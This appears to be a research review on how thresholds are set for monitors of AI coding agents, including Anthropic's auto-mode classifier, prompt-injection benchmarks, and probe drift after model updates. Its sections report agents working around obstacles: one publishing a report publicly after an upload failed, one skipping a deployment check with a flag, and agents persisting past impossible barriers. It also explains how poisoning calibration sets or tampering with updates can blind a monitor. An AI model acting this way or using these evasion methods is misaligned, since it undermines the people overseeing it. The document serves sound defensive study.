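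When the penalty for a wrong action is four times the penalty for asking, an agent should act only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. Qwen3.5-9B made the correct choice 62% of the time by default, 64% when told the penalties, and 79% when it was also allowed to reason. Fine-tuning on worked calculations raised this to nearly 100%, but the prompt still supplied the accuracy figure. Without that figure, the tuned model made one up and was right about 84% of the time.

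### Auto mode's two passes

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code sends doubtful actions to a second model pass before involving a person. A separate probe scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if the text seems to contain hostile instructions.

The classifier's prompt contains more than twenty rules for what to block, including destroying data, weakening security and bypassing review. By default it trusts only the repository the user is working in. To judge a command's actual effect, it treats a chain of joined commands as one action and reads scripts that the agent wrote earlier in the session. It also checks tasks that one agent hands to another, because the second agent would otherwise treat the first agent's instructions as the user's.

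As described earlier, the first pass gives a quick yes or no, and the second reasons about whatever the first flags. Both receive the same prompt apart from the final instruction, so the system can reuse most of the first pass's computation, and it pays for reasoning only on flagged actions. Anthropic tested the passes on synthetic data leaks as well as on the two sets of real actions mentioned earlier:

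| | Ordinary calls blocked (10,000) | Real overreaching actions missed (52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass released about 810 of the 850 ordinary calls that the first had flagged. It also released five or six of the 52 overreaching actions, and seems to have done so mostly by wrongly treating something the user had said as consent. No later check can catch an action that the first pass clears, so Anthropic tuned the first pass to miss as few overreaching actions as possible.

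The 17% miss rate represents nine of 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. A second pass that can only release actions can't reduce misses, but the size of the change depends on those five or six cases. The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed. Ji and colleagues have independently tested the classifier on deliberately ambiguous requests.

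### A second look and a new fact

The second pass did better than a stricter first pass probably would have. If the first pass's scores for safe and unsafe actions followed normal curves of equal width, its error rates would put the centers of those curves about 2.9 standard deviations apart. Raising its threshold until false alarms fell to 0.4% would then raise misses to about 41%, compared with 17% for the two passes together. Reasoning seems to extract more information from the same text, although this estimate also rests on the 52 actions.

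Ray points out that the Neyman–Pearson limit also holds for combinations of monitors and extra layers that use the same information. Once a monitor is close to that limit, rereading the same information can only reduce false alarms by increasing misses, or the reverse. New information can move the limit, making it possible to reduce both.

Whether a coding agent's push is safe can depend on where it sends the code. The same command may be routine if the repository is private and a leak if it is public. A monitor without this information has to block some harmless pushes or allow some leaks.

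Anthropic added this kind of context after a two-week exercise in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier is now given information about whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted, and whether a command would discard unsaved work. It also has explicit rules about sensitive data. Apollo then tested the updated classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Across these attacks and the ones Apollo had shared with Anthropic, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

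Anthropic did not publish false alarm rates from before and after the change, so the results show that misses fell but not whether false alarms did. The new rules may account for some of the improvement. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, reports that about 10% of its sessions include a block, but does not say how many of those blocks were correct.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

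The case for asking a person depends on how well people answer. Anthropic's August 2026 study compared 1,053 paid testers with the classifier on the same dangerous commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The dangerous command replaced a real one in a permission prompt, and it never ran, even if the tester approved it.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
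|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%. Adding their judgment to the classifier's would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Under the assumptions in the earlier example, a reviewer has to catch about 20% of unsafe actions before asking one can be worthwhile, and these testers were below that even early in a session.

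The study's limits matter for this comparison. Anthropic commissioned it to evaluate its own product. The testers worked in a test environment where mistakes could not damage anything of theirs, and developers may be more careful with their own code. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the result gives little information about the ambiguous actions that a two-threshold monitor would defer. Anthropic also did not report how often the testers or the classifier rejected harmless commands in the study.

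People may review actions better when the question deserves their attention. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Someone who sees one real dilemma a day could be a much better reviewer than someone who has just clicked through 50 routine prompts, but the study did not test that.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

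Commenting on Anthropic's results, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that auto mode beats constant approval prompts. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation. He also doubted that any such check could stop an agent from installing a malicious package that the project's own instructions told it to use. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

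### Letting the agent try another way

When auto mode blocks a safe action by mistake, the agent usually has to retry just once. The block comes with an instruction to look for a safer route and not to work around the restriction.

Making false blocks less harmful justifies a lower threshold. Suppose again that a monitor has d′ = 2, the base rate is 1 in 10,000 and a miss does as much harm as 1,000 false blocks. The best single threshold flags 1.6% of safe actions and catches 44% of unsafe ones. If retries reduce the harm of a false block to a tenth, the best threshold flags 15.9% of safe actions and catches 84% of unsafe ones. The average harm per action, from misses and false blocks together, falls from 0.072 to 0.032 times the harm of one false block before retries.

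That calculation assumes that the agent finds another route after every block and does not attempt the blocked harm again, but neither is guaranteed. At a false alarm rate of 15.9%, a harmless session would reach auto mode's limit of twenty blocks after about 126 checked actions, and the system would go back to asking the user for approval.

Designers also differ on what should happen when retries run out. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the agent may revise a blocked action twice. If the monitor rejects all three proposals, the task ends as a failure. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) block the call permanently and alert a person, who gets the full history and the feedback the agent received.

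Some limit is necessary because agents often keep trying when they cannot succeed. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) placed coding agents in front of barriers they could not get past. Once the evidence of this was clear, the agents made 39 more tool calls on average, and 34% continued until they reached the 80-step limit. Among the most persistent models, a tool for handing the problem to a person cut the share of runs that hit the limit by 37 to 73 percentage points, but it also created a risk that agents would give up on problems they could have solved.

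An agent that keeps trying after it meets an obstacle can turn to more dangerous actions. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude's next idea was to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another, a deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with a flag that skipped the check. A monitor's block is a similar obstacle, so it can change which unsafe actions the agent proposes as well as how many get through.

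### Ray's reruns with a monitor in place

Results in Ray's AgentDojo reruns differed widely between types of task, which the overall figures given earlier don't show. The agent was a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. The stricter monitor, built on the smaller model, used a threshold of 0.5, and the lighter one used 0.7. Each cell gives the figures for no monitor, the lighter monitor and the stricter monitor, in that order.

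| Tasks | Episodes | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 144 | 12 / 10 / 0 | 0% / 32% / 91% | 38.2% / 39.6% / 37.5% |
| Slack | 105 | 25 / 11 / 3 | 0% / 35% / 60% | 21.9% / 12.4% / 16.2% |
| Travel | 140 | 8 / 9 / 1 | 0% / 0% / 62% | 10.7% / 9.3% / 6.4% |
| Workspace | 560 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0% / 3% / 85% | 26.4% / 26.4% / 16.3% |
| All | 949 | 45 / 30 / 4 | 0% / 12% / 78% | 25.4% / 24.3% / 18.0% |

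The share of calls blocked was a poor predictor of lost work. In banking, the stricter monitor blocked 91% of calls and stopped every attack, yet the agent completed almost as many tasks as before, unlike in workspace. On Slack, the lighter monitor cut successful attacks by more than half, but also cut task completion by almost half.

Accuracy on fixed examples did not predict success here either. Ray tested Gemma-2-9B, one of the better models at ranking AgentDojo's instructions, as a monitor on the banking and Slack tasks. None of the three thresholds tried reduced successful attacks by more than chance could explain. In banking, the threshold that blocked the most calls stopped 35% of them, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9, and task completion fell from 41% to 33%.

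As the paired reruns described earlier showed, some attacks succeeded only when a monitor was present. Ray extends the expected-cost rule to allow for this. Let G be the extra cost that the operator should expect later on if the monitor blocks the action instead of allowing it. Blocking is then worthwhile when

p ≥ (C_false + G) / (C_false + C_miss)

If G is zero, the ordinary rule applies. Suppose a miss is as bad as 1,000 false blocks, and a block adds a 1% chance that a different harmful action succeeds later. G is then 10 (1% of 1,000), and the threshold rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. If the agent usually stops or chooses something safer after a block, G is small and the ordinary threshold is about right. An operator can estimate G only by running the agent with the monitor switched on.

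G can also depend on what has already happened, so a monitor may need a record of its own blocks. Ray gives a small example in which a blocked agent makes one more proposal. The second proposal always gets the same low score, but it is unsafe 60% of the time if the first one looked suspicious and 2% of the time if it did not. With the risk of harm limited to 5%, a monitor that stores the first score blocks 0.55 safe proposals per episode on average. One that uses only the current score and whether this is a second attempt blocks 0.86, and one that applies the same threshold at both steps blocks 1.14.

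## What happens to a threshold tuned on one benchmark?

Operators often choose thresholds on benchmarks because benchmarks contain most of the labeled unsafe actions they can get. They then use the monitor on other tasks, for other users and often with a newer language model, and its error rates can be very different under those conditions.

### Choosing and testing on the same examples

A developer who picks the best threshold on a set of examples and reports its accuracy on the same set will overstate how well it works. If a monitor gives random scores to ten safe and ten unsafe actions, a threshold fixed in advance will on average sort half of them correctly, but a threshold chosen to fit those twenty scores will on average sort about 62% correctly.

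To see why, go down the list of actions from the highest score to the lowest, adding one for every unsafe action and subtracting one for every safe action. With n actions of each kind, a threshold at any point on the list sorts n plus the running total correctly. The total starts and ends at zero, but it usually rises above zero somewhere in between, and the best threshold sits at its peak. For random scores, the average height of the peak is

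½ · (4ⁿ / C − 1)

where C is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. For n = 10 this is 2.34, so the best threshold sorts 12.34 of the 20 actions correctly on average. The effect shrinks with more data, to 55.8% with 50 actions of each kind and 51.4% with 1,000. In speaker recognition, the gap between the minimum and the actual detection cost reveals this kind of flattery.

A threshold tuned on one benchmark transfers less well to another when safe and unsafe scores overlap heavily, because small changes in the scores then move many actions across it. For two normal curves of equal width with a threshold halfway between them, raising every score by 0.2 standard deviations increases the false alarm rate from 30.9% to 38.2% if the means are one standard deviation apart (d′ = 1), but only from 2.3% to 3.6% if they are four apart (d′ = 4).

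In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) show that the threshold can matter little when scores overlap less. They tested their own detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks on 12,111 examples from 16 public benchmarks. In each of five runs, they held out a fifth of the data for testing and chose a threshold on part of the rest, which gave thresholds of 0.65, 0.20, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.55. These span almost half the scale, though the paper calls them tightly clustered. F1 still stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%, presumably because few examples scored between 0.20 and 0.65. But on the twenty overlapping actions scored earlier, a threshold of 0.20 gives seven false alarms and no misses, while 0.65 gives one false alarm and four misses.

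Goehausen and Sousa criticize other developers for tuning a separate threshold on each benchmark and for not disclosing their operating points. Their headline results use one threshold for all 16 benchmarks. But when they compare their detector with a competitor's, they choose a new threshold on each benchmark to match the competitor's false alarm rate, then measure F1 on the same examples. They acknowledge that this is "double-dipping" and slightly overstates their results.

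Anthropic's results have a milder version of the problem. Anthropic tuned the first pass of its classifier on the same 52 overreaching actions it used to measure the 6.6% miss rate, and also used them to decide whether the classifier should receive the agent's messages and tool outputs. Miss rates on new actions of the same kind are therefore probably somewhat higher than the published ones.

### A different mix of cases

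A miss rate is an average over the unsafe actions in a particular benchmark. Auto mode missed 17% of Anthropic's 52 actions. In April 2026, Ji and colleagues reported results for 253 actions they had judged from the benchmark of ambiguous requests described earlier. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 73.8% to 87.4%. They attribute the gap to the different workload and do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's.

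The 81.0% miss rate includes unsafe actions that the classifier never reviewed. Of the 253 actions, 93 (36.8%) belonged to classes that auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier. Among the other 160, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. These rates imply that, of every 100 unsafe actions, about 36 never reached the classifier, which missed 45 of the rest and blocked 19. Changing the threshold could not have stopped the 36 that skipped the classifier, so even a perfect classifier would have left a miss rate of about 36%.

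The classifier blocked 29.7% of the unsafe actions it reviewed and 31.9% of the safe ones, so a block gave almost no information about whether the user had authorized the action. Both error rates were far higher than on Anthropic's data, which suggests that the classifier could not rank the unsafe actions above the safe ones. If the threshold had only been too high, the classifier would have missed many unsafe actions but blocked few safe ones.

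That conclusion rests on one operating point and 160 actions, many of which came from the same tasks. Some of the false alarms may also reflect a disagreement about policy, because the classifier's instructions treat a vague request as insufficient authorization. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier.

Neither 17% nor 81% is the miss rate that a particular operator should expect. If a tenth of an operator's unsafe actions resembled those of Ji and colleagues and the rest resembled Anthropic's, the miss rate would be

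0.9 × 17% + 0.1 × 81% = 23.4%

If half did, it would be 49%. An operator usually doesn't know this share, so a separate miss rate for each kind of unsafe action is more useful than a single average.

The false alarm rate also depends on the mix of safe cases. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts that real users had typed into a chatbot. The MTK detector's false alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model it was used with. Chance in sampling only 200 calibration prompts might raise the true rate to 8% or 9%, but can't explain a rate of 27%.

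This looser operating point also made MTK look better at catching attacks. On Llama-2, it detected an average of 96.5% of attacks across the twelve jailbreak families but also flagged 23.6% of the real users' harmless prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend measuring false alarms on traffic similar to that seen in deployment, and reporting detection rates separately for each attack family.

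### When a new threshold is enough

In a threshold shift, the scores change but unsafe actions still rank above safe ones. The old threshold then produces different error rates, and choosing a new threshold fixes the problem.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in an appendix to *Says Block, Still Acts*. They presented the same workplace scenarios to language models in two versions, one asking the model whether to allow or block an action and the other asking it to choose its next action. They trained a probe on the model's activations in the first version and applied it, unchanged, to the second. The table shows results for one layer from each of three models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of safe cases that the probe allows, so guessing gives 0.5.

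| Model | AUROC | Balanced accuracy, old threshold | Balanced accuracy, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.972 |
| Gemma3-27B | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.997 | 0.521 | 0.924 |

For Qwen and Gemma, the probes ranked the cases perfectly but did no better than chance at the old threshold. This can happen only if nearly every score is on the same side of the threshold. Chen and colleagues then chose a new threshold using 24 labeled cases, changed nothing else about the probe, and tested it on 96 other cases.

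The perfect rankings came from a fairly easy test, because the probe's training data included scenarios of the same kinds. When Chen and colleagues held out whole families of scenarios, such as those about consent or identity, the best AUROCs were 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral. A new threshold would still help there, but it could not bring accuracy close to 100%.

### When no threshold works

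After a ranking collapse, unsafe actions no longer score above safe ones, and the monitor needs new training or new information. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found this collapse in models that process both images and text. They used two benchmarks, VSCBench and MSSBench, in which the danger of a request is supposed to depend on the picture. For example, asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food and harmful if the food is spoiled.

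Zhang and colleagues trained probes on one benchmark, set a threshold for 5% false alarms there, and applied the probes and threshold to the other benchmark. They did this in both directions with four layers from each of two models, for 16 combinations in total. False alarm rates ranged from 1.7% to 13.6% when moving from VSCBench to MSSBench, and from 55.0% to 79.5% in the other direction.

Resetting the threshold on harmless examples from the new benchmark brought false alarms back to between 4.2% and 5.1% in every combination. That success means little, since the same examples set the threshold and measured the result. Detection was very poor:

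| Probe and threshold | Detection at about 5% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Old probe, threshold reset on harmless examples | 6.4% to 14.4% |
| Old probe, best threshold in hindsight | 6.9% to 14.8% |
| Probe trained on the new benchmark | 34.4% to 88.9% |

Even when chosen using the correct labels, no threshold made the old probes perform nearly as well as the newly trained ones. The old probes' AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance.

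The 88.9% in the last row is inflated because many test questions reused photographs from the training data. When Zhang and colleagues kept each photograph in either the training set or the test set, but not both, newly trained probes detected between 29.9% and 41.3%. The old probes still detected far less.

The benchmarks probably explain the collapse. In both, a probe given the picture but not the request could usually tell harmful cases from safe ones, with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.90 on new photographs. Such a probe may have learned what dangerous pictures look like in one benchmark, which helps little on another.

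A monitor of coding agents could learn a similar shortcut if all the unsafe actions in its benchmark used the same few tools. An operator who checked only safe actions from the new setting wouldn't notice the collapse, because resetting the threshold would restore the false alarm rate, as in the 16 combinations above. To tell the two problems apart, the operator would need to check whether at least a few labeled unsafe actions from the new setting still score above the safe ones.

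### When the underlying model changes

Scores can also shift when the tasks stay the same, if a developer replaces the language model whose activations a probe reads. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured what happens when the probe and threshold are left unchanged after a model update. They examined 16 updates to public models with up to nine billion parameters and tested two of the updates on two data sets, for 18 cases in all.

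In each case, Shire and Kim trained a probe on the old model to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts and set the threshold to flag 1% of the harmless ones. They then ran the same prompts through the new model and applied the old probe and threshold to its activations. A few high-scoring prompts determine the threshold at a 1% limit, so Shire and Kim repeated the measurement with five probes and 1,000 random divisions of the harmless prompts into calibration and test sets. The table shows seven of the 18 cases. "Instruct" models are "base" models that have been further trained to follow instructions.

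| Update | False alarm rate, new ÷ old | Detection, old → new | AUROC, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first instruction training | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
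| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, a later training step | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases, fell by more than half in one, and changed less in the other seven. In the first row it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is slightly higher than these figures imply because it averages the ratios from all the random divisions.) The AUROC fell by only 0.0058 in that case and changed by no more than that in the others. An existing test for outdated probes, which flags a drop in AUROC of at least 0.05 or an AUROC below 0.70, flagged none of the 18.

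In all ten cases with many more false alarms, detection also rose, because harmful and harmless prompts both received higher scores. Someone who tested only on attacks would have thought that the update had improved the monitor. The change in the last row is more dangerous because detection fell by half while false alarms almost disappeared, so users would have had less reason to complain.

Most of the change comes from a simple movement of the scores. Shire and Kim model it by giving each harmless prompt's old score x the new value

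μ₁ + (x − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the same quantities afterwards. In a second group of updates, chosen by a rule fixed before testing, this predicted the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 measurements at various layers. Among the 22 measurements where the rate had moved noticeably, it did so in 17. If the scores were normal, a rise from 1.01% to 15.12% would take an upward shift of about 1.3 standard deviations.

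False alarms at least doubled in eight of the nine cases in the first group, compared with two of nine in the second. The first group consists mostly of base models turned into instruct models, and the second mostly of later updates. The groups also differ in how the prompts were formatted, so Shire and Kim don't conclude that later updates are safer for a monitor.

A more controlled experiment suggests that what a model is trained on matters. Shire and Kim trained the same Mistral model for 100 steps on either general instructions or safety data. At the worst-affected layer, the false alarm rate rose to 1.4 times its target after general training and 10.5 times after safety training. They ran each kind of training only once, but the result is a reason to recheck a monitor after an update meant to make the model safer.

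### Re-scoring stored safe prompts

To repair the threshold, an operator can run the safe examples that originally set it through the new model and apply the same 1% rule to the new scores. This requires keeping those examples, but no new labels or changes to the probe. With 1,000 stored prompts, it brought the average false alarm rate to between 0.98% and 1.02% in all nine cases of the first group.

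The same stored prompts can show whether a repair is needed. Across 156 combinations of case and layer, a check that counted how many of these prompts scored above the old threshold flagged 93.6% of the combinations in which the false alarm rate had doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 88.6% of the rest. A rule based on AUROC flagged 1.9% of the combinations in which the rate had doubled or halved.

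Resetting the threshold doesn't bring back lost detection. In the Mistral case with 15.12% false alarms, detection at the reset threshold was 35.1%, slightly below the 39.6% before the update. The monitor reached the 79.1% in the table only with the extra false alarms. The stored examples also have to resemble the safe actions the monitor will score, as the results with Dolly and real users' prompts show.

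An attacker who can add prompts to the calibration set can disable the monitor. At a 1% limit with 1,000 prompts, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score. When Shire and Kim added ten high-scoring harmful prompts to the set, the new threshold was higher than every harmless prompt's score, and detection fell to between 0.6% and 1.7%. Operators should make sure neither outsiders nor the monitored agent can change the calibration set.

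Recalibrating on unreviewed live traffic carries a similar risk, even if nobody changes the stored set. Shire and Kim tested a method that keeps the threshold at the same rank among recent prompts. If the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% during the update, the detection rate fell to between 20.5% and 32.0%.

Safe examples also can't show that a monitor has stopped detecting one kind of harm. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the update and tries to lower the scores of one category of harmful prompts. For one of three categories, three of five attempts succeeded without triggering either the AUROC rule or a check on the stored safe prompts. A secret set of 47 to 99 labeled harmful prompts per category exposed all three successful attacks. This check could only work because it used labeled harmful examples, and a cleverer attacker might get around it, since Shire and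 Kim designed it after seeing the attacks.

### The case for tuning on a benchmark

An operator who stopped using benchmarks would have no estimate of the miss rate, because safe actions can only be used to estimate the false alarm rate. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the 24 labeled cases turned a useless operating point into a good one.

The labeled cases have to be the right ones, though. An older study of image recognition, by Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, asked how to set a threshold for threats that nobody has foreseen. It covered 24 monitors that try to reject an image classifier's mistakes. Each faced nine threats in turn, including unfamiliar objects, blurred pictures and images that an attacker had altered. Dang and colleagues tuned each threshold on four sets of examples:

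- normal images only, including the few that the classifier got wrong;
- normal images and the threat that the monitor would face;
- normal images and the eight other threats;
- normal images and all nine threats.

The second set gave the best thresholds. Performance was worse without examples of the actual threat, so a test that tunes and evaluates on the same threat overstates how well a monitor will handle a new one.

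More surprisingly, the eight other threats were no substitute for the right one. Thresholds tuned on normal images alone did better on one overall measure and about equally well on another. Adding the other threats made results worse even when the right one was already in the set. Dang and colleagues suggest that such a varied set spreads the scores out more than any single threat does, which shifts the threshold to the wrong place. They compared rankings across 216 cases and did not summarize how much the error rates changed, so the practical effect of a poor tuning set is unclear. They also left open whether closely related threats would help.

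Tuning for the highest F1 can also produce a threshold that rejects everything. When Dang and colleagues first chose thresholds this way, 116 of 864 rejected every image in the test. Flagging everything gives a high F1 when unsafe examples are common. In Goehausen and Sousa's data, where about 73% of the examples are attacks, a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 84.4%.

For agents' actions, the main difficulty is that every unsafe example used for tuning leaves one fewer for testing. If Anthropic had tuned its threshold on 26 of its 52 overreaching actions and missed none of the other 26, the true miss rate could still have been as high as 11%. Testing on all 52 without a miss would have lowered that bound to 5.6%, but only if none of them had been used to set the threshold. Cross-validation, as in Goehausen and Sousa's five rounds, uses each example for both tuning and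 testing, but in different rounds. It estimates how well the tuning procedure works on more cases of the same kind, but not on new kinds.

### Tests that the developer can't tune to

Leaving out a whole benchmark is a harder test than leaving out random examples. Goehausen and Sousa trained their detector on 15 of their 16 benchmarks and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each benchmark. The detector performed well below its average on ilion-bench, whose role-playing prompts differ from the rest. Their ordinary five rounds of training and testing couldn't have shown this, because each round used examples from every benchmark for both.

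Public benchmarks also become less useful once developers have seen them. The University of Bologna's FVC-onGoing, a continuing online evaluation of fingerprint recognition software, keeps its test data hidden from developers, as NIST's evaluations do. For an agent monitor, the developer would have to submit the threshold along with the program, because choosing it from the hidden data would again tune it to the test. Limiting submissions would also help, since a developer who enters fifty versions and keeps the best is indirectly tuning on the hidden data.

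Apollo Research's retest of auto mode, described earlier, was a test of this kind. Anthropic never saw the attacks used in the retest, so the gains are good evidence that the strengthened classifier had not just learned the attacks Apollo had shared.

The drop in the overall miss rate from 12% to 7% is weaker evidence because it includes the shared attacks. If the old classifier had also missed 12% of the hidden attacks, catching half of those and missing 2% of the ones it had caught would leave a miss rate of about 7.8% on the hidden attacks. Anthropic cautions that even the 7% does not apply to real traffic, because Apollo built the attacks to find the classifier's weak points.

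A test on hidden data can still be uninformative. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to try 72 hidden scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without safeguards, so the monitor had almost nothing to catch. The attacks had been designed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. To measure a monitor's miss rate, a test has to include unsafe actions that the agent proposes or that the testers insert, as Apollo did.

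A hidden test also goes out of date. In *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), Apollo Research plans to repeat its campaigns periodically, for example when a developer ships a new version of a monitor or when agents become more likely to take irreversible actions. Shire and Kim recommend measuring the false alarm rate again after every update to the model that a probe reads. They recommend measuring it at the false alarm limit in use, because the result can depend on that limit. The rate doubled or halved in 11 of their 18 cases when thresholds were set for 1% false alarms, and in 6 when they were set for 5%.
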